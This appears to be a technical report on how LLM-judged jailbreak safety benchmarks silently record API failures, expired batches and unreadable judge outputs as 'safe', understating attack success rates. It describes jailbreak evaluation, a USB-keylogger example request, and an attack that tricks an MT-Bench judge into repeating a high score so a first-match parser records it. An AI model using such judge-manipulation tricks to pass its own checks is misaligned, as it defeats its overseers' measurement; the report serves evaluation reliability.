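# Silent failures in safety benchmarks graded by language models: how API errors and unreadable verdicts get scored as safe, and how to block the affected results

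## How a safety benchmark produces an attack success rate

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of harmful requests and a procedure for counting how often a model complies with them. Companies and researchers use the results to compare models, attacks and defences, and the results can influence whether a system is deployed. Benchmarks send some requests in plain form and others inside a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get around the model's safety training. A single study may produce thousands of responses from the model under test (the *target model*). This is too many for people to read, so a second language model (the *judge*) usually labels each response as harmful or not. The main result is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that the benchmark counts as producing a harmful response.

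A call to the judge can fail because the connection times out or because the benchmark's code cannot read the judge's reply. Some benchmarks then record the target model's response as safe. This lowers the ASR even though the target model's behavior has not changed, and the published number does not show why.

### One item, from prompt to label

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark that much later work builds on, splits an evaluation into three steps: writing the test cases, collecting the target model's responses, and judging those responses. One example is a request for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types) that starts running when somebody plugs in a USB stick. An attacker might reword this request as a scene in a thriller, and the reworded text is the attack prompt. If the target model complies and writes code, the attack can succeed under HarmBench's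 criteria even if the code contains mistakes, because the benchmark is meant to separate a model's safety measures from its skill.

The pipeline now builds a second prompt, for the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) includes a typical one. It contains the original request, without the thriller framing, and the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of the response. It asks whether the response really complies and tells the judge to answer with exactly one word, "Yes" or "No".

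The judge model replies in text, and code called a parser has to turn that text into a label. Gao's parser takes the first token of the reply. HarmBench's official classifier, a model trained specially for this job, also has to answer "yes" or "no". Other judges write longer replies. In UK Government BEIS's *StrongREJECT*, a version of another well-known test, the judge rates whether the target model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. A regular expression (a text-search pattern) then extracts the ratings from the reply. Where the result is a score, a threshold converts it into a yes or a no. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) runs three automated evaluators on every response and counts a success only if all three scores reach their thresholds.

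For the keylogger, the judge writes "Yes", the parser recognises the word, and the pipeline stores a 1. It would have stored a 0 for "No".

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, puts the chain into symbols. An attack $J$ turns a harmful question $q$ into a prompt $p = J(q)$, the target model $M$ returns a response $r = M(p)$, and the evaluator $E$ produces a verdict $v = E(q, r)$. With $v_i = 1$ for a successful test case and $v_i = 0$ for an unsuccessful one, the ASR over $N$ test cases is their average:

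$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

With ten test cases and four "Yes" verdicts, the sum is 4 and the ASR is 4/10, or 40%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts. With one response per prompt, changing a single stored label in such a set moves the ASR by 0.2 to 1 percentage point.

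The formula requires a verdict for every item. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) defines the evaluator as a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pair of prompt and response, and HarmBench's definition works the same way. Neither definition includes a value for an ungraded item, so whoever writes the code has to choose one, and may do so without noticing.

### Why failures tend to become zeros

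The simplest parser stores 1 if the reply is "yes" and 0 otherwise. This handles "no" correctly, but it also stores 0 for an empty reply, an apology, or "The response is harmful", which means yes but does not match "yes".

A failed API call can also be scored as safe. A long run makes thousands of calls, so programmers usually catch errors ("exceptions") to keep one timeout from stopping it. The code that catches the error has to return something, and "not harmful" or an empty string is an easy choice. Many data tools skip blanks when they add up a column, so if the analyst divides the sum by the total number of items, every blank counts as a 0. A design with three evaluators per response, like the one Timm and colleagues use, has more places for this to happen. If such a pipeline treated a lost score as a 0, one lost score would be enough to keep a successful attack from being counted.

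If two of the four "Yes" replies in the ten-item example never arrive and the pipeline stores a 0 for each, the ASR falls from 40% to 20%.

The same bug would probably be found quickly in an accuracy benchmark, where 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one. If the parser cannot read a fifth of the answers, the model's score drops, and its developers, who expected a better score, look for the reason. In a safety benchmark, the bug makes the model look safer, and a team that has just spent months on safety training has little reason to doubt that result. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, and it does not apply to everyone. A researcher with a new attack wants a high ASR and would likely investigate an unexpectedly low one.

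Similar silent errors can occur earlier in the pipeline. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, against a Llama 2 model, a small mistake in handling whitespace cut the ASR by 28%. Many whitespace characters disappear when tokens are converted to readable text, so the mistake leaves little trace in the output, and Beyer and colleagues note that such mistakes raise no obvious errors. Small samples also make them harder to notice. If the attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If 12 of those successes were wrongly scored as zero, the measured ASR would be 42%, still within that interval.

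The effect on the ASR depends on the *default label*, the label that a pipeline stores when it has no verdict. A pipeline that stored "harmful" after every failed call would raise the ASR instead. A pipeline can also have no default label. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* dataset uses the usual coding, 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 for a refusal, but leaves out unclear and empty verdicts, which can also shift the rate. The StrongREJECT software library can retry with a different judge model when the first returns an invalid response.

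### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

An ASR can also be misleading because of a *wrong verdict*, where the judge read the response and gave a clear but incorrect answer, which the pipeline recorded accurately. A verdict is *missing* if the pipeline never obtained one for that item, whatever label it stored. The results file can show the same 0 for a harmful response that the judge misread and for one that no judge ever saw.

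Most research on judges deals with wrong verdicts, and the 2026 audits found many. Gao took 596 responses from HarmBench's validation data, each labeled by three people, and compared the majority label with the output of four judges. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the ASR each judge would have given for these responses.

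| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |

The low end of this very wide range is not a fair guide to judges in general, because the three general-purpose judges were small open models in a compressed 4-bit form, and Gao did not tune their prompts. Newer judges do better but still miss many successful attacks. Timm and colleagues tested their evaluators, which run on GPT-5.4-mini, against 600 human-labelled jailbreak attempts. The evaluators agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of attempts. They wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. They count an attempt as successful only if three scores pass at once,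 which presumably contributes to this pattern.

Judge errors can also inflate the ASR. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to several attacks. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output a judge rates most likely to be harmful, so the judge has many chances to mark a harmless output as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks before correction for these false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The labels provide little information about missed harm, because people labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged.

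The direction of a judge's errors can also vary between benchmarks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) audited WildGuard, a widely used open judge, and reported an accuracy of 0.880 and a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.517. The researchers had registered predictions of at least 0.90 and 0.8. On adversarial harmful prompts, most of WildGuard's errors were false alarms. But in *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that WildGuard caught only 23% of unsafe responses to adversarial Chinese prompts and rarely raised a false alarm. Their reference labels came largely from other language models, with experts checking samples, so the two audits are not strictly comparable. Still, a correction factor from one benchmark may be badly wrong on another.

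All of these figures cover only the items that a judge graded. Yang and colleagues could not convert 119 of WildGuard's outputs, or 625 from another judge, NeMo Guard, into labels. They excluded these outputs from the accuracy figures and stated that the figures apply only where the conversion worked. This is a sensible way to audit a judge, but a judge could agree with humans 95% of the time in such an audit and still return nothing usable for a fifth of the items in a benchmark.

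The ungraded items may also differ from the rest. Schwinn and colleagues left proprietary models out of their study partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions. They worried that interrupted runs would bias which data were selected.

An audit can also blame the judge for a fault in the code that calls it. If auditors sample the stored labels without checking that each one came from the judge, a default label of "safe" on a harmful response will look like the judge's mistake, and the team might replace a judge that works well.

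### When the target model's response is missing

The call to the target model can fail too. Suppose it times out and the pipeline saves an empty string as the response. The judge receives the empty string and answers "No", and the parser stores a 0, even though the target model never answered the attack. Checks on the judge alone won't catch this error, because the verdict is correct for the text the judge received.

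How to treat a blank response depends on where it came from. Yang and colleagues had three blank responses among 37,660 records and labelled them safe, reasoning that an empty response gives no harmful help. Three records are too few to affect their results, and the reasoning is fair if the model itself returned nothing. It does not hold if the connection dropped, because a second attempt might have produced a harmful answer.

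After a failed judge call, the target model's response is normally still on disk, and another call can grade it. A failed target call leaves no response to grade, so the attack has to be rerun. If the results file keeps only the final 0, nobody can tell from it whether an item needs regrading, a new attack, or neither.

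## API errors recorded as refusals or safe responses

The most common reason an item has no verdict is that a call to a model failed. Benchmarks often reach their models through an *API*, a web service that the model's provider runs. The benchmark's code sends a prompt as a web request and receives a three-digit HTTP status code and a body of text. A code of 200 normally means the request worked. Codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request or the account, and codes in the 500s indicate a problem on the provider's side. The provider's software library, or SDK, turns most error codes into exceptions, which stop the program unless its code catches them.

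### From a caught exception to a stored 0

The pseudocode below uses one function to call both the target model and the judge, as a small evaluation script easily might.

```
function ask(model, prompt):
    try:
        return call_api(model, prompt)
    on any error e:
        return "ERROR: " + e            # placeholder text

response = ask(target, attack_prompt)
reply    = ask(judge, grading_prompt(request, response))

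if first_word(reply) is "yes":  store 1
otherwise:                      store 0
```

Suppose the judge call fails because the provider's servers are busy. The function that made the call catches the exception and returns "ERROR: overloaded" as if the judge had written it. The parser checks the first word, doesn't find "yes", and stores a 0.

If the target call fails, the judge grades the placeholder, much as it graded the blank response described earlier, and the parser again stores a 0. Either way, the program runs to the end and exits normally.

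Returning placeholder text when an API call fails is convenient because the rest of the code needs no special case for errors, but later steps then can't reliably tell errors from answers. A placeholder containing the word "ERROR" can at least be found by searching. An empty string is less informative, and even a human reader could mistake a polite placeholder such as "Unable to respond at this time" for a refusal. In a pipeline that uses scores, the placeholder may be a number, such as the lowest score on the scale, which leaves no text to search for.

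### How providers report failures

Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, OpenAI's *Error codes* and Google's *API errors* list the codes a client can receive. The three companies use different codes for the same problem and sometimes one code for several problems.

| Failure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Can a retry help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit left, or spending limit reached | 400, 402 or 429 | 429 | 429 | Not until the balance or limit changes |
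| Too many requests | 429 | 429 | 429 | Yes, after a wait |
| Overloaded servers | 529 | 503 | 503 | Often, after a wait |
| Timeout | 504, sometimes 500 | `APITimeoutError` in the Python library | 504 | Depends on the cause |

When an account runs out of credit, every later call fails. OpenAI returns an error code such as `credit_balance_exhausted` and warns that retrying will not restore access. Anthropic returns a 402 for billing problems, a 400 when usage reaches a limit the customer set, and a 429 when it reaches the monthly cap for the account's tier. That 429 lacks the usual header telling the client how long to wait, and calls keep failing until access resumes. In the sketch above, all the remaining items would get a 0.

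Judge calls are cheap, but a large run can still use up a small budget. *How it works*, a manual page for the red-teaming tool ai-blackteam, puts a judge call at about $0.001 and a full benchmark of 40 targets at about 120,000 calls, or $120. With $100 of credit, the last 20,000 calls would fail. If a pipeline like the one in the sketch graded one target at a time, the last six targets would have an ASR of exactly 0%, and somebody would probably investigate. If it graded the items in random order, each target would lose about a sixth of its verdicts, and an ASR of 30% would drop to roughly 25%, which looks like a normal result.

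A client also gets a 429 when it sends more requests or more text per minute than its account allows, but this error can be resolved by waiting. OpenAI has a separate `slow_down` code for traffic that grows too quickly, which a client can receive even when it is within its per-minute limits. A benchmark that collects all its responses and then sends them to the judge at once could run into this. The failures would probably come in bursts, and each one that persists after the last retry is scored as 0.

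Spending limits and rate limits share a status code, so a benchmark script that checks only the status code treats them alike. It may wait and retry after the credit has run out, then give up and store the default label. OpenAI tells developers to read the more specific `error.code` field for billing errors. The script also has to handle errors that persist after automatic retries. Anthropic's SDK, for example, retries temporary failures twice by default and then raises an exception.

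Overload means that the provider lacks the capacity to serve the request at that moment. The client may have done nothing wrong, and the same request often succeeds later. According to Google Cloud's *API errors*, a 500 from the Gemini models on its cloud platform can also mean that the service throttled a request because of overload. OpenAI's Python library raises `RateLimitError` for a 429 and `InternalServerError` for a 503. A programmer who wrote careful retry code for `RateLimitError` may have left `InternalServerError` to a general "on any error" clause, and default labels tend to come from such clauses.

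Timeouts are more complicated because either the service or the client can end the request. Google uses 504 when its service cannot finish before the deadline and 499 when the client closes the connection first. Anthropic sometimes sends its timeout error with a 500 instead of a 504. A retry may work if a busy network caused the delay, but it will probably fail if the text is too long to process in the time allowed. Google advises setting a longer timeout in that case.

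Timeouts may also remove verdicts mainly on successful attacks, if longer judge prompts time out more often. The judge's prompt contains the response being graded, and a refusal is often a sentence or two, while a response that complies with a harmful request can run to pages. I know of no measurement of this effect in a safety benchmark, and it would be smaller in a pipeline that cuts responses to a fixed length, as Gao's does at 512 tokens.

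### Expired batch requests

Providers also sell a batch service for large jobs, which both OpenAI and Anthropic recommend for evaluations. The client uploads thousands of requests at once, pays half the normal price, and collects the results within 24 hours. Requests that the provider hasn't processed by then expire.

OpenAI's *Batch API* says that successful replies go to an output file and expired requests go to a separate error file, where each has an empty response and the code `batch_expired`. Someone who downloads only the output file sees no sign of an error. When they join the verdicts to the full list of items, each expired request becomes a blank that counts as 0.

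Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a single results file that marks each request as succeeded, errored, canceled or expired. This makes a missing verdict easier to notice, but the batch's overall status does not show it. That status changes to "ended" once processing is over, even if many requests expired, so a script that waits for "ended" and then reads whatever text it finds may miss them. The batch's request counts give the number for each outcome.

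The client can resubmit expired requests in a new batch. For errored requests, Anthropic's sample code separates those that the client can resend unchanged from invalid ones that someone has to correct first. Neither provider guarantees that results come back in the order of the requests, so the client has to match them by the ID it gave each request. A script that matches them by position can attach verdicts to the wrong responses, labeling a safe response unsafe or an unsafe one safe.

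In *Batch api, expires after 24 hours*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Thomas reported that nearly all requests to two models had been expiring for several days. Another user had the same problem, and a later reply pointed to a fix. Nobody in the thread mentions a safety benchmark.

### Errors inside a successful reply

A program can check every status code and still miss an error. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models from many providers. According to its *Errors and debugging*, it sends the status 200 as soon as a provider accepts the request, before the model has produced any text. If the provider then fails, the status can no longer be changed, so the client receives a 200 whose body contains an error object and no answer. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with streaming, where the client receives a reply in pieces and an error can arrive after the 200.

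If the benchmark's code is strict, it raises an exception when it tries to read the missing answer field, and the "on any error" clause catches it. If the code is lenient, it returns an empty string for the missing field, and the parser turns that into a 0 without raising an exception. OpenRouter advises checking the body for an error field even when the status is 200. Whether a retry helps depends on the reported error, and OpenRouter will often have tried a backup provider already.

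A reply can also be empty without containing an error. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps count towards the maximum length that the client sets. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, OpenRouter returns a 200 with empty content and gives "length" as the reason for stopping. Sending the request again does not help, but raising the limit does. I think judges are especially prone to this problem, because a programmer who asks for a one-word verdict may set a very low limit. If the team later switches to a reasoning model as the judge, most of the replies could come back empty.

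### Server overload counted as refusal

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, documents a case in which API errors became a finding about a model's safety. The study gave four language models the same task 100 times each: to attack a deliberately vulnerable server Erdem had set up. The API errors were target-side, meaning they came from calls to the models under test. Fixed rules assigned the labels, with no judge to detect refusals.

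A control program read each reply and recorded a phase for it, such as COMPLETE or UNKNOWN. For Google and OpenAI models, it recorded REFUSED when the provider reported that a safety filter had intervened. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it recorded REFUSED after any status code other than 200, except rate-limit errors, which it retried. Anthropic's service ran short of capacity while Erdem was collecting the Claude runs, and 91 of 1,135 calls (8.0%) returned a 529 status code, all of which the program recorded as REFUSED.

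The program then handled these server overload errors as if the model had refused. If a REFUSED came at either of the first two steps, the program sent a new message stressing that the work was legitimate. If it came later, the program ended the run. Of the 100 Claude runs, 42 contained at least one of these errors, and the errors cut 39 short. The share of affected runs is much larger than the share of failed calls because a run made about 11 calls on average, and a single failure after the second step could end it.

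An earlier draft of the paper reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. After one REFUSED, the next phase was also REFUSED 87.8% of the time, which the draft called a "refusal trap". In fact, the REFUSED results clustered because calls made a few seconds apart reached the same congested service. This suggests that one quick retry would often have failed.

Erdem later reviewed the full logs and withdrew the claim. All 91 entries contained the same text, "CLAUDE ERROR (overloaded_error): Overloaded". These replies took half a second on average, compared with 2.2 to 5.0 seconds for Claude's real ones, so the service had probably rejected the requests before they reached the model. In one run, Claude had cooperated for four steps under the same prompt before the fifth call failed. Other developers reported the same error during the same period. A keyword search for refusals in ordinary prose found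 none, and the audit found no refusals by any of the four models.

To catch failed runs, the study's software deleted any run in which every phase was UNKNOWN, which Erdem took to mean a total API failure, and repeated the run up to three times. The overload errors could not trigger this check because the control program had already labelled them REFUSED. Even if they had been labelled UNKNOWN, the check would have missed the typical truncated run. Erdem describes such a run as one normal phase followed by two marked REFUSED, and a single normal phase was enough for a run to pass.

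The errors also lowered the measured success rate of the attacks, and correcting the label did not fix that. Claude completed the whole attack in 61 of 100 runs. It succeeded in all 58 runs without an overload error and in 3 of the 42 runs with one. The paper nevertheless compares the 61% with 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had no comparable errors.

61% is clearly too low as an estimate of how often Claude completes this attack when its API is available, because it counts runs truncated by API errors as failed attacks. Erdem argues that the errors do not bias Claude's rates because they had nothing to do with the model's behavior. I don't think this justifies counting the truncated runs as failures. It would be a better argument for excluding them, though that would also be imperfect, since longer runs had more chances to hit an error and the uninterrupted runs came mostly from early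 in the collection period.

Erdem now recommends logging provider errors separately from refusals and other model outcomes. The audit was possible because the control program had saved the error text next to the wrong label. If it had saved an empty string instead, the short response times would have been one of the few remaining clues.

### When the status code is misleading

Separate categories for provider errors help only if the code can recognise the error. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had difficulty recognising errors when they tested commercial data and tool APIs from 27 vendors. The APIs provided services such as people search, and none were judges or safety benchmarks. The researchers sent slightly altered requests, for example with a misspelt parameter, to see whether each service reported an error or quietly returned a wrong result.

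When clients sent requests too quickly, one vendor rejected them with a bare HTTP 400, which normally means that the request itself is invalid, instead of the usual 429. If the researchers had taken the 400 at face value, they would have wrongly recorded that the vendor rejected a parameter. Erdem's draft contained the same kind of mistake, with a provider's lack of capacity recorded as a property of the model.

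Their remedy was to slow down and repeat every call that returned a code in the 400s. A throttled request should succeed once the request rate drops, while an invalid one will fail every time. Repeating the calls takes little effort and would also work for judge calls. It is especially useful because many programs deliberately don't retry a 400, reasonably assuming that an invalid request will stay invalid.

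Retrying a request does not always show why it failed, though. Anthropic's API returns a 400 error on every attempt when a spending limit has been reached, even if nothing is wrong with the prompt. OpenRouter returns a 403 both when the budget is spent and when a provider or filter declines to process the content. A program that counts every repeated 403 as a refusal would record budget errors as safe responses. To tell these cases apart, it has to read the error details as well as the status code.

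### Judge-side cases

No one appears to have published an account of a safety benchmark that counted responses as safe because its judge ran out of quota before grading them. The way the code works makes this failure possible, and Erdem's study shows a very similar one on the target side. I don't find the lack of published cases very reassuring, because the failure lowers the ASR without producing an error message, and finding it afterwards would require the judge's raw replies and a reason to reread them.

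Software documentation shows that developers anticipate judge failures but handle them in different ways. According to ai-blackteam's *The four verdicts*, the tool marks a failed API call as ERROR and leaves it out of its success and block rates. But if the call to the judge fails, the evaluator falls back on keywords and text patterns, according to ai-blackteam's page on costs and scoring. This fallback doesn't automatically score the item as safe, and it may be a reasonable way to keep a run going. However, a judge outage in the middle of a run would change the grading method for the remaining items, so two models in the same table could have been graded by different rules.

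NVIDIA takes a stricter approach in NeMo Gym, its software for building environments to train and test language models. The function that calls the judge checks the HTTP status before parsing the reply. If the call fails, the function raises a dedicated `JudgeError`, and the software writes the item to a separate file of failures. The parser never receives the error as a reply, so it can't store a 0 for it. A status check alone would miss errors that OpenRouter returns with a 200 status, so the parsing step has to reject those.

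*EviSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that process both images and text, also keeps provider failures in separate files. Its code retries failed calls and excludes any that still fail from the number of judged items. A reader can see that a model has, say, 460 judged items instead of 500, although the missing 40 might differ from the rest.

A record of failures can also get lost between two steps of a pipeline. FutureSearch's *Error Handling* describes a commercial research tool, not a safety benchmark. The tool marks a whole task as failed if any row fails, reports the number (for example, "3/50 rows failed"), and keeps the reason for each failure. But if the user passes the result straight to another operation, only the completed rows go forward. In a safety benchmark built this way, the first operation would collect the target model's responses and the second would judge them.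 The second could finish with 47 out of 47 rows completed and no error, and someone who looked only at its output would not know that the benchmark had started with 50.

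## Unreadable judge outputs and fallback parsing

A judge call can succeed and still leave an item without a verdict. The provider returns a 200 status and some text, but the parser finds no verdict in the text or picks out the wrong word. Checks for API errors won't catch this. The stored label then depends on the rules the programmer wrote for replies that break the expected format.

### From the strict format to the default label

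Many judge prompts ask for JSON, a text format that gives every value a named field. According to the testing tool Promptfoo's *llm rubric*, the judge should return an object with a written reason, a score between 0 and 1, and a `pass` value of true or false. Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT also requires JSON with particular field names.

Judges don't always follow these instructions. They may wrap the JSON in a code block, introduce it with a sentence, rename a field or answer in prose. Programmers therefore add looser parsing rules that run only if the strict one fails. eval_harness, a small personal project, first tries to parse the whole reply as JSON, then looks for a JSON object inside other text, and finally searches for the scores with a regular expression. The sketch below does something similar for a safety judge, and adds a keyword search and a default label.

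```
function read_verdict(reply):
    # strict format: the whole reply is JSON with an allowed verdict
    data = parse_json(reply)
    if data.verdict is "safe" or "unsafe":   return data.verdict

    # looser pattern: "verdict", punctuation, then an allowed word
    if reply contains verdict + punctuation + (safe or unsafe):
        return that word

    # keyword search: the first "safe" or "unsafe" anywhere
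    if reply contains the word safe or unsafe:
        return whichever comes first

    # default label
    return "safe"
```

A label from any rule after the strict one is a *fallback parse*. Some fallback parses are much riskier than others. LiteLLM, which routes requests to many models, treats JSON inside a code block as a normal verdict, according to LiteLLM's *llm as a judge*. This is harmless because the marks around a code block don't affect the verdict. A keyword search is riskier because it can mistake another word in free text for the verdict, and the default label doesn't depend on the reply.

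### One harmful response, four judge replies

Suppose the target model has written working keylogger code, as in the earlier example, and the correct verdict is "unsafe". The table shows four replies the judge might give and the value the sketch would store for each, where 1 means a successful attack.

| Judge's reply | Rule that sets the label | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| `{"reason": "The code records keystrokes.", "verdict": "unsafe"}` | Strict format | 1 |
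| `{"reason": "The response opens with a warning, then gives working code that` | Default label | 0 |
| `{"reason": "", "verdict": ""}` | Default label | 0 |
| `The advice on safe use changes nothing. The code works, so the response is unsafe.` | Keyword search | 0 |

The reply that stops in mid-sentence hit the token limit. It isn't valid JSON because the closing bracket is missing, and it contains no verdict for the looser rules to find. Promptfoo's format puts the reason before the verdict, so truncation removes the verdict. If the judge had written its verdict first, the pattern rule would have found "unsafe" despite the truncation. There is still a good argument for putting the reason first, since a judge that reasons before it decides may decide better.

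Like timeouts, truncation may remove mostly "unsafe" verdicts, because explaining why a long response is harmful usually takes more words than noting that the target model refused.

The object with empty fields is valid JSON. The sketch rejects it only because its strict rule accepts just two words as a verdict. A rule that accepted any valid JSON and stored a 0 for every verdict other than "unsafe" would store a 0 for the empty string. No fallback rule would run, so a count of fallback parses would miss the item.

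The judge's verdict in the prose reply was correct, but the keyword search stopped at "safe" in "safe use". A cruder search for the letters "safe" would score even the one-word reply "unsafe" as safe. Searching for "unsafe" first fixes that problem, but then "I see nothing unsafe here" counts as a successful attack. Keyword errors can therefore raise or lower the ASR.

All three zeros are missing verdicts under the definition used here, because the pipeline never obtained a label from the judge's reply. A better parser is enough to recover the verdict from the prose reply if the pipeline saved the raw text. The truncated reply requires another judge call with a higher output limit. The empty object also requires another call, perhaps with a different prompt or judge, since the same request may produce another one.

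### The same outputs under two parsers

The largest documented parser effect comes from computer security. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) evaluated a small language model they had trained to classify security log entries. For each entry, the model wrote a short report naming the threat type and severity. They ran two parsers on the same 50 reports and compared the extracted labels with the correct ones.

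| Measure | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Threat type correct | 0% | 76% |
| Severity correct | 58% | 58% |

The strict parser searched for a field called `THREAT_TYPE`, but the model wrote "Threat Type". The parser ignored case but required the underscore, so it extracted no threat types. It raised no error and scored all 50 answers as wrong. The tolerant parser accepted a space, an underscore or a hyphen, and showed that 38 of the 50 answers were right.

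Both parsers read the same saved reports, so a change in the model can't explain the difference. Empty or truncated reports, or a comparison with the wrong answer key, would probably have lowered severity accuracy too. Severity accuracy stayed at 58% because the severity field has a one-word name, which the strict parser could match once it ignored capitals. The fault therefore had to be in how the strict parser handled the threat field.

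The experiment doesn't fully support Garware and Zisad's claim that the field name caused the whole gap, because the tolerant parser also mapped detailed answers to broad categories, which the strict parser did not do. For example, it turned "sql injection - union" into "SQL INJECTION". The field name is enough to explain the 0%, but they report no test that corrected only the name, so it is unclear how much of the 76% that correction would have recovered. They also did not measure how often the tolerant parser turned a wrong answer into a right one.

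The system's original evaluation reported a threat accuracy of 68%. For the new study, Garware and Zisad retrained the model with the same settings and applied what they describe as the original parser, but the measured accuracy was now 0%. They don't explain the change. Perhaps the first version of the model wrote the field names as the parser expected and the retrained one did not. If so, a benchmark team could have the same failure after a judge model is updated, even if the team hasn't changed its own code.

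The parsed text in this case came from the tested model rather than a judge, and the benchmark did not measure safety. If a judge wrote its verdicts under a field name that the parser didn't recognise, and the default label was "safe", the ASR would be 0% for every target model, and somebody would probably question that result. The error would be harder to notice if the judge used the wrong name in only a tenth of its replies.

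Partial failures of this kind are common in tests of general ability. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end each answer with the words "Final answer:" and then extracted the answers with regular expressions. On open-ended mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B got the format wrong more than 60% of the time and Qwen-3 32B around 20%. Parsing failures alone lowered Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy by 29 percentage points and its ranking by about 13 places. Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, but the much smaller Llama-3 8B lost less than one point to parsing failures.

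Here, too, the parsed text came from the tested models. A safety benchmark normally uses one judge for all its targets, which makes the comparison fairer but not completely fair, because the judge's reply depends on the response it is grading. If one target model writes much longer responses than another, or responds in a different language, the judge may break its format more often for that target.

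### Parse failures by language and prompt

The best evidence on how language affects judges comes from software engineering. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models grade AI-written code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. The comments were harmless, but the parsed text was written by judges, as in a safety benchmark.

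Katzy and colleagues gave each judge a list of 26 error types and five comments on the same piece of code. The judge had to return JSON with the errors it found and a quality label for each comment. They compared four prompting methods, including a chain-of-thought prompt that told the judge to reason through seven steps before classifying. They translated everything into the language of the comments, including the JSON field names, which their parser mapped back to English.

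Most judges had low failure rates overall, but some combinations of judge, language and prompt did very badly:

| Judge | Prompt and language | Problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Not specified | Unparseable reply | Over 20% |
| LongCat Flash Chat | Chain of thought, all five languages | Unparseable reply | Consistently elevated |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Chain of thought, Greek | Unparseable reply | High, but near zero in most other settings |
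| Qwen3-VL-235B | Chain of thought, Polish | Valid JSON with empty fields | Over 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Chain of thought, Dutch | Valid JSON with empty fields | Over 80% |

The unparseable replies included malformed JSON, refusals that broke the format, and text that repeated itself until it was cut off at the 10,000-token limit. That limit is generous, so raising it would probably not have stopped the repetition. A plain retry might not have helped either, because Katzy and colleagues had set the judges to give the same output for the same prompt.

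A team that ran a small trial of Qwen3-VL-235B in English, or with a simpler prompt, might reasonably conclude that its output was reliable. If the team then ran a multilingual safety benchmark with the chain-of-thought prompt and a default label of "safe", most of the Dutch items would get a 0. The target model would seem much safer in Dutch than in English, and because researchers expect safety to vary between languages, the team might well publish the difference as a finding.

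Choosing a prompt by its agreement with human graders wouldn't necessarily prevent output failures. In the study, chain-of-thought prompting agreed most with the human experts, although by a small margin, but it also had the worst output failures. A trial run has to measure both agreement and output failures in every language the benchmark uses.

Another prompting method divided the 26 error types into seven groups and made a separate judge call for each group. Splitting the task can make each call easier, but it also creates more chances for a call to fail. If 2% of calls return an unreadable reply and the failures are independent, about 13% of items will have at least one failed call, since $1 - 0.98^7 \approx 0.13$. Safety benchmarks that score refusal, specificity and harm in separate calls have the same problem on a smaller scale.

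### When a looser rule finds the wrong verdict

Making a parser more tolerant can recover verdicts it would otherwise miss, as it did for Garware and Zisad, but a tolerant parser can also extract a label that the judge did not intend. That label looks like any other verdict, so a search for blanks or error messages will not find it.

In MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 and puts the rating in double square brackets. The reference parser takes the first bracketed number it finds, and it accepts single brackets as well. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, used this parser while studying attacks in which an answer contains text meant to trick the judge into giving it a high rating. They noticed that an attack could succeed by getting the judge to repeat a bracketed 10 early in its reply,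 because the parser stored the 10 even if the judge later gave the answer a 1.

Gros and Gleave repeated the experiment with a parser that took the last match, which could greatly lower the attack success rate. Their study counts an attack as successful when it fools the judge into giving a high rating, so this rate differs from the ASR used elsewhere in this report. The same parsing problem can still occur in a jailbreak benchmark where 10 means fully harmful. If the judge first explains that a refusal would earn a bracketed 1 and then gives the response a 10, a first-match parser would store the 1.

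Taking the last match is better for judges that reason before giving a verdict, but it fails if the judge comments on the scale afterward. A more cautious parser would collect every match and accept the label only if all of them agree. Replies with conflicting matches would then count as missing verdicts, which is inconvenient but keeps the problem visible.

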